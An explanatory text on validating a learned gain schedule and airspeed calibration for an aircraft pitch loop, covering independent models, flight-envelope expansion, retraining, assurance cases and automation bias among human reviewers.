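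### Seven steps for a learned gain table

Suppose a search has produced the 20-by-20 gain table for the pitch loop. Each step below can reveal some wrong answers and miss others.

| Step | Wrong answer it can catch | Wrong answer it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record the search and freeze the table | A score that is high only because of many trials or reused clearance cases | A design that violates a requirement nobody wrote down |
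| Compare with a hand-tuned table | A gain that departs from the 1/Q rule for no good reason | A gain that is wrong in both tables because they share a model |
| Analyse sensitivity | A gain that exploits a glitch in the model's data | A gain that ignores an effect missing from the model |
| Check on an independent model | A gain that works only because of a mistake in the first simulator | A gain that relies on bad wind-tunnel data in both models |
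| Test in hardware and piloted simulation | A reversed sign, extra delay or a pilot-induced oscillation | A gain that suits the simulator's aerodynamics but not the aircraft's |
| Expand the flight envelope in steps | A real margin smaller than the predicted one | A gain that fails in ice, with a rare loading or between test points |
| Monitor in service | A gain that no longer suits a worn or differently loaded aircraft | A gain that fails rarely and without warning |

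The record should include the simulator version, the random seeds, the score, the constraints, and every trial and scenario the search used. Weiser and colleagues kept the aircraft model and the controller in separate version-controlled projects, each tied to one version of their shared interface. The software showed a conflict if someone combined incompatible versions. If an engineer changes an entry in the frozen table after seeing the results of a later test, the team has to repeat that test on new cases.

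For a fair comparison, engineers should put reasonable effort into the hand-tuned table and test both tables in the same fresh turbulence. Suppose most learned gains are within 2 dB of the hand-tuned ones, but the gain at Mach 0.85 is 5.6 dB higher. If the hand-tuned loop has a 12 dB gain margin there, the learned one has 6.4 dB and passes, but the engineers still need to know why the gain is so high. If the learned table performs no better overall, they can use the hand-tuned one and skip the remaining work.

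To find a physical reason for a high gain near Mach 0.85, engineers change one part of the model at a time and repeat the search there. Suppose the gain stays high when they change the actuator lag or the centre of gravity, but not when they smooth the curve of elevator effectiveness, which has a dip based on one wind-tunnel reading. If a repeat measurement confirms the dip, the gain compensates for a weaker elevator. If someone mistyped the reading, the gain is wrong, even though every margin calculated from the model looked acceptable.

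A second model, even one developed separately, helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose each of two aircraft models misses 5 per cent of easy effects and 55 per cent of hard ones, and one effect in ten is hard. Each model then misses 10 per cent of all effects. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss the same effect 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent only among effects of equal difficulty, the figure is 3.3 per cent.

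The second, independent model also must not be used for tuning. Konatala and colleagues describe repeating the worst-case search and retuning until the search finds no more failures, then running a Monte Carlo campaign. This procedure suits the first model but not the second.

Hardware tests begin with the table lookup. Engineers should run flight conditions in every one of the 361 cells between the table's entries, because a single condition can exercise all the lookup code while using only one cell. In the DLR's ground test, the team moves the airflow vanes by hand and checks that the control surfaces move the right way. They also hold the stick over until a surface reaches its limit, then reverse the stick to see whether the controller recovers promptly. The aircraft is standing still, so the test can't show whether the feedback loop is stable. Weiser and colleagues ran the full ground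 test on the final software before flight, which matters because a late correction could introduce a new error.

In flight, the team starts at a moderate speed and measures the gain margin at each step. Suppose it gets these results.

| Test point | Predicted margin | Measured margin | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 dB | 9.8 dB | 0.2 dB |
| 2 | 9.0 dB | 8.3 dB | 0.7 dB |
| 3 | 8.0 dB | 6.8 dB | 1.2 dB |
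| 4 | 7.0 dB | Not flown | 1.7 dB if the trend continues |

All three measured margins meet the 6 dB requirement, but the fourth would probably be 5.3 dB. A suitable criterion is to stop the test if the projected margin at the next point is below 6 dB. The team should write this down before the first flight, because people can easily justify continuing when the aircraft is booked and only one point is left. The DLR team tried to leave at least two days between later flights to analyse and fix problems.

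Once the aircraft is in service, engineers can compare elevator movements with the resulting pitch rates from flight to flight. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring a learned system's inputs and outputs for drift, but calls practical guidance for the operational phase vague. Statistical evidence from service also accumulates slowly. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in a year without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still one per 100,000 hours.

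### What changes for a learned calibration

Engineers can check a learned airspeed calibration against an independent reference instrument, much as they check learned gains against an independent model. If they trained the calibration against a trailing cone, they can check it with speed runs measured by satellite navigation, which don't share the cone's errors. They compare the calibration with an ordinary correction curve instead of hand-tuned gains. A sensitivity analysis should show that the correction depends on things that disturb the air at the static port, such as angle of attack and flap setting. If it depends on the date or the aircraft's serial number, the network may have learned a fault in one reference instrument.

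Redundant channels should get their calibrations from different sources, for example a trailing cone for one, a pacer aircraft for another and calculated airflow for the third. This makes a shared error less likely, but it also makes healthy channels disagree more. Suppose each sensor has a random error of 0.3 per cent. With one shared calibration, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when two channels differ by 1.3 per cent. If separate calibrations each add an independent error of 1 per cent, the threshold has to rise to 4.4 per cent. A fault that makes one channel read 3 per cent low would then go unnoticed. In the pitch loop, that error would use about 0.5 dB of gain margin if the schedule relied on the faulty channel. This loss is usually acceptable in return for protection against a large error in all three channels.

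### After retraining or a change to the aircraft

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Hours flown before the change count towards the new version only if engineers have good reason to think the change did no harm. They note that software engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two products are.

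Engineers can measure how much a new gain table differs from the old one. If no entry rises by more than 0.5 dB, no gain margin in the pitch loop falls by more than 0.5 dB. If the smallest margin was 7 dB, the new table keeps at least 6.5 dB at every condition the old clearance covered. The team can then recalculate the phase margins, repeat the ground test and fly a few of the most critical points. If a new search changes many gains by several decibels, the team should start again from the frozen record. The old flights still help to validate the aircraft model, but the margins measured in them apply only to the old gains.

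After retraining a network, engineers have to compare the old and new outputs across the whole input range, using the proof methods for networks where possible. They also need new reserved test cases if results from the old ones influenced the retraining.

The work engineers must repeat after a change to the airframe depends on what the change affects. An antenna mounted ahead of a static port may alter the airspeed calibration, and therefore the gains the schedule selects. A larger tailplane changes the aircraft's response to the elevator, so engineers have to update the model, repeat the clearance and expand the flight envelope again. A new actuator with the same maximum rate may still add delay. In each case, the gains may no longer be right even if the gain file is unchanged and its checksum matches.

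### An assurance case for the pitch loop

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "The learned gains are safe" is too vague. A usable claim would be that, up to Mach 0.87, with the centre of gravity between 20 and 30 per cent of the chord and no ice, the pitch loop with version 7 of the gain table keeps a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees, and pilots can control the aircraft safely.

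The table sketches an argument for that claim. The argument needs all five supporting claims to be true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carries version 7 | Checksum and ground test | A technician could later load the wrong file |
| The model meets both margins in all the stated conditions | Fresh grid and mu proof | The proof uses a simplified model |
| **Weakest link: the model matches the aircraft with the new gains** | Independent model, and flight measurements up to Mach 0.80 | Nobody has measured the margin near Mach 0.85, where the learned gain is unusually high |
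| Measured airspeed is within 5 per cent | Satellite speed runs | The runs covered only steady flight |
| Pilots can fly safely with these margins | Piloted simulation and flight tests | Only a few pilots took part |

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats such an argument as an approximation to a logical proof and asks the argument's writers to record doubts about it, called defeaters, and how each was addressed. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones. An undercutting defeater, such as the lack of flight data near Mach 0.85, weakens the step from evidence to claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a measured margin of 5 dB.

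The least certain claim deserves most of the effort. If the engineers are 99 per cent confident in each of the other four claims and 80 per cent confident that the model matches the aircraft, their confidence that all five are true is at least 76 per cent. Perfect evidence for the other four would raise that minimum only to 80 per cent. They would do better to measure the margin at Mach 0.85, limit the aircraft to Mach 0.80, or go back to the hand-tuned gains at high speed.

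These percentages are judgements. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* cites Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. A well-organised case can persuade its own writers too easily, so someone outside the team should look for defeaters and have the authority to delay the flight.

### The engineer as reviewer

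Much of this evidence depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and people tend to check a machine less when it is reliable, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. Those participants did worse at monitoring than participants without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

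An engineer reviewing a gain table has more time and training than someone in a laboratory flight task, so the size of the effect may be very different. But the conditions for it are present in the review. After 390 sensible entries, a reviewer has little reason to expect a bad one, and checking all 400 at one minute each takes almost seven hours.

Before opening the learned table, the reviewer can write down the gains expected from the 1/Q rule at 20 conditions and how large a difference would need an explanation. A program can then rank all 400 entries by how far they depart from the rule, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the largest departures. The review should also include some entries that follow the rule, because the rule itself may be wrong at those conditions.

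Reviewers should also see the failed trials and the unexplained results. If the search software writes a summary of why its gains are good, reviewers should form their own view before reading it. The engineer still has to choose the requirements, decide whether a physical explanation is believable and set the stop criteria, because these decisions can't be made from the search's score.

Companies could measure how well such reviews work. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties "proved" by formal methods later turned out to be false. For gain tables, a colleague could put ten deliberate errors into a copy that can't be loaded into an aircraft and count how many the reviewers find. If they find six, they probably miss about four in ten real errors, provided the real ones are no harder to spot.
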